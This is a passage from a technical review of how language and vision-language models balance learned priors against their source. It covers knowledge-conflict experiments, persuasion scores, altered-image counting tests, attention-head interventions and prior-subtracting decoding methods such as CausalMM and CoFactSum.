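Gupta and colleagues then trained BART to write the correct summary even when they altered its internal representation of the article in the way most likely to cause mistakes. This cut the rate for Asian names to 4.42%, but the summaries overlapped less with human-written ones. The same training hardly changed Flan-T5.

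In *Bias in News Summarization*, Steen and Markert (2023) made versions of 683 news articles in which the same people had male or female first names, titles and pronouns. The summarisers they tested, including Llama-2 chat models, were about equally likely to mention a person whichever gender the person was given. The bias they did find was mostly in invented content. For example, when an article's executive was named Melissa Levin, BART called her the company's first female executive, which the article didn't support. The prior seems to have influenced what the models added more than what they selected, which fits the view that it mainly supplies details that the source leaves out.

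### Swapped answers in passages

In question answering, researchers can run a simpler test by replacing the answer in the source passage. In one example from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took a passage reporting that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917 and changed "Germany" to "Taiwan". When they asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

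The main model was T5, an encoder-decoder like BART, fine-tuned on a dataset called Natural Questions. Longpre and colleagues kept only the questions it answered correctly with the original passage, and sorted its answers to the altered passages into original, substitute and other. Their memorisation ratio is

M = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ)

where pₒ is the share of original answers and pₛ the share of substitutes. If a model gives 20 original answers, 50 substitutes and 30 others, the ratio is 20/70, or 29%.

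The ratio leaves out answers that match neither the original nor the substitute, although the altered passage caused those too. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 of these answers and found that nearly half were hallucinated. In one case, the altered passage gave the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" as "Chile" instead of "The Crazy Chicken", and the model answered "the oiled bird".

T5's ratio was 29.5% on questions it had seen in fine-tuning. On new questions it was 27.1% if the answer had appeared somewhere in the fine-tuning data, but only 1.5% if it hadn't. So the ratio here mostly measured memory of the fine-tuning data, and pretraining contributed little. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) made the same comparison with more realistic substitutes, and also found a lower ratio for unseen answers after adjusting for the mix of questions.

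Larger models relied more on memory. As T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, the ratio on questions with familiar answers rose from under 15% to at least 50%. The ratio rose even for unseen answers with the largest model.

The quality of the training passages also mattered. When Longpre and colleagues trained T5 on passages that contained the answer less often, it gave the original answer more often in the test, presumably because it had learned that passages were unreliable. Adding passages with swapped answers to the training data had the opposite effect, cutting the ratio from 29.5% to 2.6% on seen questions and from 27.1% to 1.9% on new questions with familiar answers. Accuracy on unaltered questions with unseen answers rose from 32.9% to 40.0%.

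These experiments vary the training, so they show that fine-tuning causes a model to rely more or less on memory. They also show that a model with a high ratio may still be able to read the passage.

A failure to follow the swap isn't always due to the prior either. The passage about 1917 still contains a date and a declaration of war that fit Germany but not Taiwan, so a careful reader might suspect a mistake. People asked to find the answer chose the substitute for 82% of swapped passages and the correct answer for 91% of the originals. T5 was especially resistant to absurd swaps. When a name or other text replaced a number, it gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those in its training.

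*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) uses this to explain why studies of knowledge conflicts disagree. It cites a 2024 experiment by Xie and colleagues (a different Xie from the one behind CoCo), in which models followed the text 96% of the time when it was fluent and supported the false answer throughout. It also reports that the memorisation ratio in *Rich Knowledge Sources* fell below 3.6% when the model had 50 to 100 passages instead of one. A text with a single swapped word is therefore a weak source, and experiments that use one probably overstate how often models follow their prior over a consistent document.

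### Persuasion and susceptibility

Sorting answers into three groups misses any change too small to alter the top answer. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, instead compare the probabilities of all possible answers. Their persuasion score for a context c and a question q is

persuasion(c, q) = Σ P(a | c, q) log [P(a | c, q) / P(a | q)]

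where the sum runs over the answers a. This is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

Suppose a model answering a question about the capital of Slovenia gives "Ljubljana" a probability of 0.9 and "Oz" 0.1. After reading "The capital of Slovenia is Oz", it gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The persuasion score is

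0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) = −0.30 + 1.66 = 1.36 nats

A context that changes nothing scores zero.

The susceptibility score describes the question instead of the context. It is the average persuasion score over many contexts. This average equals the mutual information between context and answer, which is how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the answer, only if P(a | q) is the model's answer distribution averaged over all the contexts. That distribution may differ from the one the model gives with no context.

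For example, suppose there are two equally likely contexts, the one about Oz and another that gives the two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The average persuasion is 0.68 nats when measured from the probabilities without context, but 0.28 nats when measured from the average over the two contexts, 0.55 and 0.45. Only the second figure is the mutual information. The size of the effect depends on the reference, as it does with the no-source run.

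Du and colleagues tested the scores mainly on Pythia-6.9b, an open model, using 122 topics such as capitals and official languages. If the persuasion score measures persuasion, contexts that move the model toward their claim should score higher than contexts that don't. They scored significantly higher for 59% of topics on open questions but only 34% on yes/no questions, which is modest support. One likely reason is that KL divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction, so a context can score highly by moving the model away from the context's claim. Du and colleagues also suspect simple word associations, such as "not" in the context making "No" more likely.

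They used the susceptibility score to test whether context changes a model's answers less when the subject is familiar from training. For each topic, they compared real people or places with invented ones. The real ones had significantly lower susceptibility in 73 of the 122 topics on open questions and 61 on yes/no questions. Pythia's training text is public, so they could also count how often each name occurred near its answer. Susceptibility fell as this count rose, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity explains at most part of the variation in susceptibility.

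*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), which uses a version of the persuasion score, reports that models were harder to persuade about facts that change over time or are disputed. It found that whether a fact was of this kind predicted resistance better than the fact's popularity did. This result is awkward because up-to-date documents are most useful for facts that change.

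To give the score a direction, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, measure whether a context brings the answers closer to a chosen target. Their targeted persuasion score is

targeted persuasion = W(answers without context, target) − W(answers with context, target)

where W is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another by moving probability between answers. In the basic version, only the target's probability matters, and the score is the change in it. In the example it is 0.7 if the target is "Oz" and −0.7 if it is "Ljubljana". This is the same subtraction that CoCo makes for a single word.

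Another version of the score measures how much closer the output gets to the target. If a model rates a film from 0 to 9 and the target is 9, a context that moves all the probability from 4 to 7 reduces the distance to the target from 5 to 2, so it scores (5 − 2)/9, or 0.33.

Nguyen and colleagues used this version to give Qwen2.5 models nine positive reviews and one negative review of a film, in different orders. The negative review had more influence at the start or end than in the middle. The ratings the models wrote did not show this pattern.

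The targeted score needs a finite list of possible answers, which a summary doesn't have. A researcher could apply it at the word where a summary gives someone's nationality, but the score would miss additions that nobody had thought to list.

### Conflicts in current models

Current models follow swapped answers more readily than the models in these older results did. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B assigned a higher probability to the passage's false answer than to its own answer in 88% of cases on one set of altered passages and 98% on another.

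*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) uses news events from before and after the models' training data ended, to separate questions whose answers could be in that data from questions whose answers couldn't. For each of the 3,629 questions, Lai and Huang wrote a fluent passage supporting a false answer. One prompt let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge to give the answer it believed. Another, called Verify, told it to check the passage's reliability and then either answer from the passage or decline to answer. The table gives the share of false answers that each model adopted.

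| Model | Earlier events, own judgement | Earlier events, Verify | Later events, own judgement | Later events, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 80.5% | 94.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 93.4% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 88.8% | 76.9% |

Under the first prompt, every model adopted fewer false answers about events its training data could have covered than about later events. For GPT-5.1, the gap is nearly 50 points. The questions differ between the two periods, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of stored knowledge, but it is hard to explain without that effect.

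The comparison between prompts is a controlled experiment because the questions and passages stayed the same. For o4-mini, changing the instruction raised adoption on earlier events by 53 points. The weight of a model's prior can therefore change with the prompt, and a measurement made under one prompt may not apply under another.

Lai and Huang count adopting the false answer as an error because they want true answers, but in a summary, adopting it would be faithful to the source. When GPT-5.1 rejected a false passage under the first prompt, it was following the prompt, so these rejections aren't hallucinations. *Three Regimes* cites a similar result from Sun and colleagues, in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that call for its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained a plausible false claim. On short questions, strong models now seem more likely to follow a false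 source than to override it.

A test on generated text found very little overriding of the source. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, had nine open models turn short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. Some lists were true, some were made false by swapping in real names or dates, and some contained invented names or dates. Kimi K3 rated the faithfulness of each text from 1 to 5. The false lists scored only 0.049 points lower than the true ones, and the invented lists 0.030 lower.

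Even that small gap may come from the judge. Kimi K3's scores were more generous than the human raters' by 0.35 points on true lists and 0.16 on false ones, a difference of 0.19, which is nearly four times the measured effect. DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed less well with the human raters, and its scores gave a gap of 0.177 between true and false lists. With that judge alone, the experiment would have seemed to show a clear effect of the prior.

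The facts were obscure, which also weakens the test. The best model classified lists as true, false or invented with 54% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing. If a model hasn't learned a fact, little in its training conflicts with a false version of it. However, the large models' texts scored almost the same whether the model had classified the list as true (4.94) or false (4.92), so missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

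Models still occasionally override the source. When the list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620, despite a prompt instruction to preserve every value. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of a Karel Kryl album because the singer hadn't been born yet.

The effect was much larger in Zahraei and colleagues' paired documents, but some of those documents made claims about safety, and refusals counted as failures. A wrong date for a Czech battle gives a model much less reason to depart from the source. The two results are compatible if models rarely override the source on ordinary facts but often do so on claims that post-training has taught them to resist.

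### Altered pictures of familiar objects

Pictures provide a harder test because the model can't copy the answer from the source. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered images of familiar things, including animals, logos, flags and chessboards. For example, they added a third leg to a chicken or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini to count the legs or stripes.

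All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched what common knowledge would suggest. They counted the legs of altered animals correctly only 2.12% of the time. GPT-5 and Grok-4 did similarly badly.

The perfect score on unaltered pictures shows that the models knew the usual numbers, but not that they could count, since the prior alone gives the right answer. As a control, Vo and colleagues used grids of dots or tally marks in which one cell broke the pattern. The models could not have learned a number for that cell in training, yet they were right only 22.44% of the time. Much of the failure on familiar objects might therefore remain without any language prior. More than half of the wrong answers on the grids matched the surrounding pattern, which suggests that the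 models also fill in what the rest of a picture leads them to expect.

Other results suggest that poor vision is not the full explanation. A simple classifier could tell the number of legs from the output of the models' vision components with 95.26% accuracy, so the information was available to the rest of the network. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, accuracy rose to 38.14% and the share of answers that matched the prior fell to 35.12%. The background helps identify the object, so removing it should weaken the prior. But removing it also leaves less to look at, which could make counting easier.

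Adding the object's name to the picture is a cleaner test, because it triggers the prior without changing the feature to be counted. This lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points. The language-prior explanation predicts a drop, but accuracy was already so low that it could not have fallen much further.

"How many legs does this animal have?" could also refer to the species rather than the animal in the picture. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by showing recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asking what colour the object is "here" or "usually". The ambiguity probably explains little of Vo and colleagues' result, though, because telling the models to rely only on the image barely helped.

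*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) extends the test beyond counting, to clothing, industrial objects and medical images, and also finds that errors systematically follow the prior.

The contrast between images and text fits the Bayesian account. Qwen3-8B preferred the altered passage's answer in at least 88% of cases, probably because it could copy the words from the passage. A model has to work out a count from the image, so its evidence is weaker and a prior of the same strength determines the answer more often.

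Reasoning doesn't reliably fix this. *BaseRSI* (2026) tested recent closed models on two of Vo and colleagues' pictures, with 21 runs per picture across seven levels of reasoning effort. In every run, the model counted two legs on the three-legged bird. Only GPT-6.1 Terra counted the wolf's fifth leg, and it did so in all three of its runs. An open model in the same paper listed the wolf's legs one by one with their positions, but stopped at four.

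## Tracing the prior and the source inside the network

Changing a source and watching the output shows whether a model used the change, but not where in the network the source lost its influence. For Vo and colleagues' altered pictures, the vision components' output contained the number of legs, but some later part of the network did not use it.

Researchers trace the prior and the source inside the network in two ways. Attribution divides the credit for an output word among the input tokens of a single run. Intervention changes a value inside the network and measures how the output changes. Only intervention measures a causal effect, although people often read attributions as causal too.

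### Dividing the credit for a translated word

A translation model predicts each word from the source sentence and from the prefix, which is the part of the translation it has already written. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, estimated the share of each using layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the score of the model's top-ranked word and works backwards through the network. At each layer it passes a neuron's credit to the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to how much each one raised its value. If neuron A adds 3, B adds 1 and C subtracts 2, then A gets 75% of the credit, B gets 25% and C gets nothing. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so for every word

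share of source + share of prefix = 1

The source accounts for all of the influence on the first translated word, because there is no prefix yet. In an English–French model, the source's share fell as the translation grew longer.

To imitate hallucination, Voita and colleagues replaced the prefix with the opening of an unrelated French sentence. The source's share dropped sharply at every position, even when the false prefix was a single token. This fits the last step of the four-step argument, in which later words build on an error.

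The size of the drop depended on training. In ordinary training, a translation model only continues correct prefixes, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Voita and colleagues compared this with minimum risk training, which scores the model's own complete translations, and found that the model trained this way kept the highest source share after a false prefix. Replacing 10% of the prefix words with random ones during training also raised the source share, while replacing source words lowered it.

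Increasing the training data from 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs also generally raised the source's share. Within a single training run, the share first fell and then rose. Rohrbach and colleagues' captioning models also came to rely on the image late in training.

However, the prefix's share does not measure the prior's influence, because the prior is in the network's parameters and this method assigns credit only to input tokens. If a word in the source triggers a sentence that the model memorised in training, the method credits the source. There is also no obviously right way to divide the credit for a word like "UCI", which the model needed both the article and its training to produce.

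### Hallucinated translations

Other early evidence also came from hallucinations that researchers induced. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) inserted an unknown-word token into the prefix and kept the cases in which a reasonable translation became almost entirely wrong. Its attribution method, ALTI+, showed that the model largely ignored the source in those cases.

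Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, instead studied hallucinations that an English–Chinese model produced without being given a false prefix. They misspelled or capitalised words in source sentences, or inserted a random token, and collected 2,200 cases in which the translation became unrelated to the source. In one case, after a sentence about the group Republicans Abroad lost a few letters, the model translated it as a notice that administrators may keep or delete any comments under their control.

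The source's share was slightly higher for these hallucinations than for the normal translations, by about 0.1. This contradicts the simple prediction that a hallucinating model relies less on its source. The prior could still be responsible, because a notice about comments is the sort of stock text that a prior would supply. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work that traced hallucinations from damaged sources to memorised training examples. The damaged sentence may have triggered such an example, and the attribution method would then have attributed the output to the source.

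The pattern of influence within the source did change. In a hallucination, fewer source tokens had a large influence, and the same tokens remained influential from one output word to the next. In a normal translation, the influence moves through the source sentence as the model translates it. Xu and colleagues built a detector from these patterns, and it outperformed several larger detectors on hand-labelled translations of undamaged text.

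The source's share can still help detect hallucinations. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022) tested it on natural hallucinations, and *HalOmi* (2023), a later benchmark, adopted it as the best of that paper's detectors that use only the translation model's internals. *HalOmi* also reverses the calculation to find omissions, measuring how much the translation used each source token. But the 2022 paper found that measuring the similarity between the source and the translation detects hallucinations better. A low source share therefore seems to signal only some hallucinations.

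### Patching one run into another

Activation patching, the standard way to test a component by intervention, needs two prompts that differ in one detail. Suppose article A says a factory will be in France, and article B is identical except that it says Italy. The score is the log odds of "France" over "Italy" as the next word.

1. The researcher runs the model on A and records the score, say 4.
2. The researcher runs it on B, records the score, say −4, and saves the network's internal values.
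3. The researcher runs it on A again, but replaces the output of one component with its saved value from B.
4. If the score is now 2, the patch has moved it by 2 of the 8 points that separate the two articles.

In Pearl's terms, the component is a mediator, and the drop from 4 to 2 is the natural indirect effect of the article through that component. Researchers call this use of patching causal mediation analysis. To measure the direct effect, they run the model on B while holding the component at its value from A. If the score is −3, the direct effect is 7. The two effects add up to 9, which is more than the total effect of 8, because the component interacts with the rest of the network.

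A researcher can also set a component's output to zero, which is called ablation, or multiply it by some factor. These changes are easier because they need no second prompt, but they can put the network in a state that no real input would produce.

### A stored fact against a copied one

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin et al., 2024) looked for the components that determine whether a model follows its prompt or its stored knowledge when the two conflict. The prompts have the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The faithful continuation is "Google", which the model can copy, and the factual one is "Apple", which it has to recall. GPT-2 small (2019) favored the copied word in 96% of 10,000 prompts, and the larger Pythia-6.9B favored it in about 70%.

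Each layer of these networks contains attention heads and an MLP block, which processes each token position separately. Both add their results to a running list of numbers at each position. Ortu and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to these intermediate results, to see which word each component favoured. In GPT-2, the attention heads mattered more than the MLPs, and the contest took place after about the fifth of twelve layers.

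Two heads in the last two layers accounted for about 70% of the total push towards "Apple". They directed most of their attention to "Google" and lowered its score, instead of raising the score of "Apple". Ablating both heads reduced the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to "Google" by five raised the share to about 50%, as did the same change to three heads in Pythia.

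So the network favored the stored fact partly because it suppressed the word from the source. From its outputs alone, a model with such heads would appear to have a strong prior, although part of the cause is how it handles the source. The Bayesian division between prior and evidence may therefore not correspond to separate parts of the network.

In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments. They found that GPT-2 recalled the right fact for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts when the false sentence was left out, although the original paper had described all of them as passing this test. After they filtered the data, the main findings held for GPT-2 and Pythia. They then varied the prompts for GPT-2. The table gives factual answers as a share of factual and copied answers combined.

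| Prompt | Unmodified | Attention of the two heads × 5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Redefine", then the sentence repeated | 5.0% | 46.2% |
| "Review", then the sentence repeated | 1.9% | 30.8% |
| "Validate", then the sentence repeated | 6.3% | 50.2% |
| "Redefine", then a question | 49.8% | 94.0% |

Asking "What company developed iPhone?" instead of repeating the sentence had about as much effect as changing the heads. Much of the model's apparent trust in the source was probably a tendency to finish a repeated sentence the same way. The 94% is also less impressive than it looks. The model gave some other word in more than 1,300 of the 4,329 modified runs, so suppressing the copied word doesn't ensure that the model recalls the fact.

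Increasing the two heads' attention made factual answers the majority in only three topic categories, all related to vehicles or technology. More than half of the original prompts were about cars or electronics, and many of those contained the answer in the product's name, such as "Honda Aviator".

In Llama 3.1 8B, a more recent model, Dotsinski and colleagues found no small group of heads with a comparable effect. Ablating the strongest copying head raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%, and boosting the two heads that most favoured the fact raised it by the same amount. The effect may be spread over more heads in Llama, or the logit lens may have missed the important ones. Either way, the clear result from GPT-2 is weak evidence about how current chat models resolve a conflict.

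### Switching off half of an attention head

Vision-language models make the separation easier, because the source consists of image tokens and everything else in the prompt is text. The split that Cheng and colleagues make inside each attention head is exact, because the head's output is a weighted sum over earlier tokens. They multiply each route by a gate that is normally 1, and set the gate to 0 to switch the route off. If S(i, t) is the model's score with image gate i and text gate t, then for each head

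image effect = S(1, 1) − S(0, 1)

text effect = S(1, 1) − S(1, 0)

For a yes/no question, S is the log odds of "yes" over "no". For a caption, it is the log probability of the word the model is about to write.

Suppose the question is whether a picture contains a fork, and one head has these invented scores.

| Image route | Text route | Log odds of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.5 |
| off | on | 0.8 |
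| on | off | −0.4 |

The image effect is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the image route pushes towards "no". The text effect is 0.5 − (−0.4) = 0.9, so the text route pushes towards "yes" and wins. To summarise the balance, Cheng and colleagues define a Visual Reliance Index:

VRI = |image effect| / (|image effect| + |text effect|)

Here the index is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 0.25, so the image accounts for a quarter of the combined size of the two effects. The index does not reflect the direction or absolute size of the effects. Effects of +0.3 and +0.9 would also give 0.25, and effects of −0.003 and +0.009 would give almost exactly the same value even though the head would hardly matter.

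Measuring these effects exactly takes one extra run per route. For a network with 32 layers of 32 heads, that would be 2,048 runs for every word. Cheng and colleagues instead estimate all of them from one ordinary run and one gradient calculation, which gives the rate at which the score changes as each head's output changes:

estimated text effect = gradient · text part of the head's output

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers item by item and adding the results. The estimate assumes the score changes at a constant rate as the gate closes. If closing the text gate by 1% lowers the score by 0.009, the estimated effect of closing it completely is 0.9.

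They compared these estimates with exact effects for 32 heads on each of 50 questions. The correlation was 0.90 for image effects and 0.86 for text effects. Both signs were right for 86.7% of the heads, and the rest were misclassified. The estimates were less accurate for randomly chosen heads, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.70.

### What happens when the text route is weakened

Cheng and colleagues use the estimates to change the model's output during generation. Among heads whose two routes push in opposite directions, they select those with the lowest index. They multiply the text route by a number between 0 and 0.5 if the text supports the current word and the image opposes it, as in the fork example, and by a number between 0.5 and 1 if the reverse is true. They leave the image route unchanged.

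The table shows some of the results. The yes/no questions, about whether a particular object is in a picture, come from the POPE benchmark. The caption results use the CHAIR measure.

| Test | Model | Unmodified | Text route weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no accuracy | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 81.4% | 87.7% |
| Yes/no accuracy | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.3% | 89.9% |
| Captions naming an absent object | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.8% | 34.2% |
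| Captions naming an absent object | Qwen-VL-Chat | 50.2% | 32.4% |

LLaVA's captions still mentioned about 78% of the objects that were present, so it didn't avoid errors just by saying less. Each word took 2.3 times as long to generate. Some of the improvement may come from tuning, because LLaVA's reported accuracy of 88.4% on one of the three sets of POPE questions is the best result from trying many ranges of layers on that same set.

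These results show that weakening selected text routes reduces hallucination in these models, but they are less convincing evidence for the proposed mechanism, in which the text route overrides the image. When Cheng and colleagues intervened only on heads where the text supported the word the model was about to write and the image opposed it, 34.7% of LLaVA's captions named an absent object. When they intervened only on heads where the image supported the word and the text opposed it, the figure was almost as low, at 35.2%. In this second group, the text route was lowering the word's score, so by the paper's own estimates, weakening that route should make the model more likely to write the word, even if it is a hallucination.

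Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that changing several heads at once may have effects that the estimates for single heads don't capture. The change may also affect later words through the values the network stores for each position. Whatever the explanation, most of the gain doesn't seem to depend on finding heads where the text overrides the image.

### Scrambling the attention

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Modality Prior-Induced Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, intervene on the attention weights themselves. Their method, CausalMM, compares the normal run with a counterfactual run in which the weights are wrong on purpose. They tried replacing the weights with random numbers, making them all nearly equal, and reversing them so that the least attended token gets the most attention. In the vision component they also tried shuffling them across the image.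 The model then chooses its next word using the score

normal score + γ × (normal score − counterfactual score)

where γ sets the strength of the correction. This is a form of contrastive decoding, which subtracts the scores of a weakened run. The correction favours words that depend on the model's learned pattern of attention over words that it would predict with scrambled attention.

CausalMM, which scrambles the attention in both the vision component and the language model, raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE questions about everyday photographs by 5 to 6 points, for example from 83.5% to 88.9% on the easiest set. OPERA, which doesn't use a causal graph, scored higher on that set (89.2%) but lower on the hardest one (81.1% against CausalMM's 83.7%). Random attention weights worked best as the counterfactual, and in the language model they worked best in the early and middle layers. CausalMM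 didn't fix some errors, such as LLaVA's claim that a fridge contained strawberry-flavoured yogurt.

Zhou and colleagues describe the priors as confounders, meaning common causes of the attention and the output, and say they remove the confounding by back-door adjustment, a statistical correction for data in which nobody controlled the cause. But they set the attention weights themselves, so there is no confounding left to correct.

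The subtraction measures the effect of normal attention compared with scrambled attention. Attention in the language model collects image and text information, so scrambling it disrupts the use of both. The improvement in accuracy therefore doesn't show how much of the original error came from the language prior.

### The layer where the image begins to matter

*Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (Long, Oh and colleagues, 2025) examines whole layers instead of single heads. The researchers run a model on a question with and without the image. At every layer, they compare the two internal representations of the last token, using a distance that is zero when they point in the same direction.

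Long and colleagues sort the questions into those whose answer changed when the image was removed and those whose answer did not. In the early layers, the average distance is about equal for both groups. From a certain layer on, it is clearly larger for the questions whose answer changed. They call this layer the visual integration point, and they found one in all 60 combinations of ten models and six datasets. It came at around layers 18 to 20 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B on all the datasets, and at around layers 20 to 22 in Gemma-3-4B. In larger Gemma models it came at a similar relative depth, about 60% of the way through.

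Part of this finding follows from how Long and colleagues formed the groups. A model computes its answer from the last layer's representation, so if the answer changed, that representation must have changed too, and some separation between the groups is expected by the end of the network. The finding is informative because the separation starts so late, and at nearly the same layer on different datasets. Long and colleagues chose the layer by eye for their main results, though they also describe an automatic method.

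Their measure of how much the model uses the image, total visual integration, is the distance between the two runs' internal representations, averaged from that layer to the last one. They treat a low value as a sign of a strong language prior. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on VLind-Bench, a test designed to expose language priors, the measure had a rank correlation of 0.72 with whether the answer was correct. The correlation was only 0.15 when the distance was averaged over the earlier layers, and 0.30 when the two runs' outputs were compared instead. The advantage over comparing outputs was much smaller elsewhere, and for InternVL3-8B on another test it nearly disappeared (0.57 against 0.56).

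A large distance shows that the image changed the representation, but the change may have been in the wrong direction. Du and colleagues' persuasion score has the same limitation. When Long and colleagues used an existing method to increase Qwen's attention to images, total visual integration nearly quadrupled, from 0.038 to 0.144, but accuracy rose only from 50.0% to 52.3%.

The distance also worked much less well when they first used the logit lens to translate the representations into word predictions, and the correlation on VLind-Bench became slightly negative. Ortu and colleagues relied on the logit lens to find their attention heads, so this result is another reason to be cautious about applying their approach to newer models.

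### Why attention share is not a causal effect

Many studies estimate a model's use of an image or document from the share of attention it gets, which is convenient because the weights are available from a single run. But an attention weight only determines how much of a token's information a head passes on. The token's effect on the output also depends on what that information is and how the rest of the network uses it.

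Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two image tokens. Information from one raises the score of "yes" by 1 per unit of attention, and information from the other lowers it by 1. The image then has 100% of the attention, but its effect is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0

The image's share can also change for reasons unrelated to the image, because a head's weights must add up to one. The network computes a positive number for each token and divides it by the sum over all tokens. If the numbers for the image tokens add up to 1 and those for the text tokens add up to 4, the image's share is 20%. If the text total falls to 1 and the image total stays the same, the image's share rises to 50%.

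Cheng and colleagues found that, across heads and POPE questions, the image's share of attention had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the estimated size of the image effect, but was almost no help in predicting its direction. The image route pushed towards "no", which may well be the correct answer, in 50.3% of cases overall and in 51.5% of cases among the tenth of heads with the highest image share.

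Long and colleagues also found that average attention to the image had almost no correlation with Qwen's accuracy on either of two tests (0.09 and −0.04), although the correlation reached 0.50 for InternVL on one of them. In translation, attention can even contradict attribution. For fluent hallucinations, Xu and colleagues' relevance method showed influence concentrated on fewer source tokens than in normal translations, while the attention weights suggested that it was spread over more.

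### Why one head need not explain the output

Intervening on one head measures a causal effect, but that effect is specific to the head, the score and the way the head was changed. Suppose two heads each carry the information that a picture contains no fork, and either one is enough to make the model answer "no". Switching off one head doesn't change the answer, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters, although switching off both would change it. If the model instead needs both heads, switching off either one changes the answer, and each appears to be responsible for the whole effect.

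A head's measured effect also depends on the kind of intervention, because zeroing its output, scrambling its attention and patching in its output from another picture test different things. Zeroing a head could have an effect because the network needs some input from it, while patching has none because the head's output is the same for both pictures.

Writing a caption also involves many decisions. Cheng and colleagues tested this by limiting when they intervened on LLaVA, using shorter captions than the main test allowed.

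| When they weakened the text route | Captions naming an absent object |
|---|---|
| First word only | 45.3% |
| Every word | 34.2% |
| Only words for objects that CHAIR checks | 33.4% |

Intervening only on the first word was much less effective than intervening throughout the caption. Intervening only on object words was slightly better than intervening on every word, but it requires a list of those words in advance, which is available for the benchmark but not in ordinary use.

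Such a method finds no conflict when the image route and the text route support the same wrong answer. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a pink banana that the vision component already represents as yellow. Both routes then support "yellow", and weakening the text route can't restore the pink because the image route doesn't carry it.

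## Subtracting the prior while the model writes

If a language prior causes unsupported words, subtracting its estimated effect from each prediction should remove those words. Several methods try this. Before choosing each token, they run the model twice, once with the source and once with it removed or damaged, and subtract part of the second result from the first.

Subtracting the prior while the model writes tests the hypothesis more directly than scoring finished summaries does, because it changes the output of the model that makes the errors. But errors can also fall for reasons unrelated to the prior, and critics have shown that such reasons account for much of the reported improvement in image description.

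### CoFactSum

CoFactSum applies CoCo's subtraction to a summariser's own predictions. Dong and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Ling, Xie and colleagues, in *Enhancing Factual Consistency in Text Summarization via Counterfactual Debiasing*, describe a later version. Their causal graph divides the source into important information U and irrelevant information R, and adds the language prior P. Removing the joint effect of R and P from the total effect leaves

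Y(u, r, p) − Y(u*, r, p)

Both runs include the prior and the irrelevant passages, and only the important passages are missing from the second.

CoFactSum estimates that second term in two ways. One is to mask the article tokens that receive the most attention at the current step, so the mask changes from word to word. The other is a copy of the decoder that Ling and colleagues deliberately trained to do the job badly. Its training lowered the probability of the correct word when the copy saw only the important tokens, and raised it when the copy saw only the rest. The score of each candidate token is

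P(yₜ | x) − s × [a × P(yₜ | x′) + b × P′(yₜ | x)]

where x′ is the masked article, P′ is the retrained copy's probability, and a and b set the strength of the subtraction. The words so far are the same in every term. The factor s runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a small classifier that estimates how likely the current token is to be an error.

Three annotators compared CoFactSum's summaries with those of PEGASUS, the summariser it was built on. On XSum, they judged CoFactSum more faithful in 29.33% of cases, equally faithful in 62% and less faithful in 8.67%. CLIFF, which trains a summariser to tell faithful summaries from unfaithful ones, beat PEGASUS in 17.33% of cases and lost to it in 20%.

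But ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written summary, fell from 39.06 to 37.23. In one example, PEGASUS wrote about the alleged illegal employment of more than 100 workers at takeaways in Cardiff, though the article gave neither the number nor the city. CoFactSum left out both invented details but also dropped the word "alleged", writing of an operation "targeting illegal immigrants working in the takeaway food industry".

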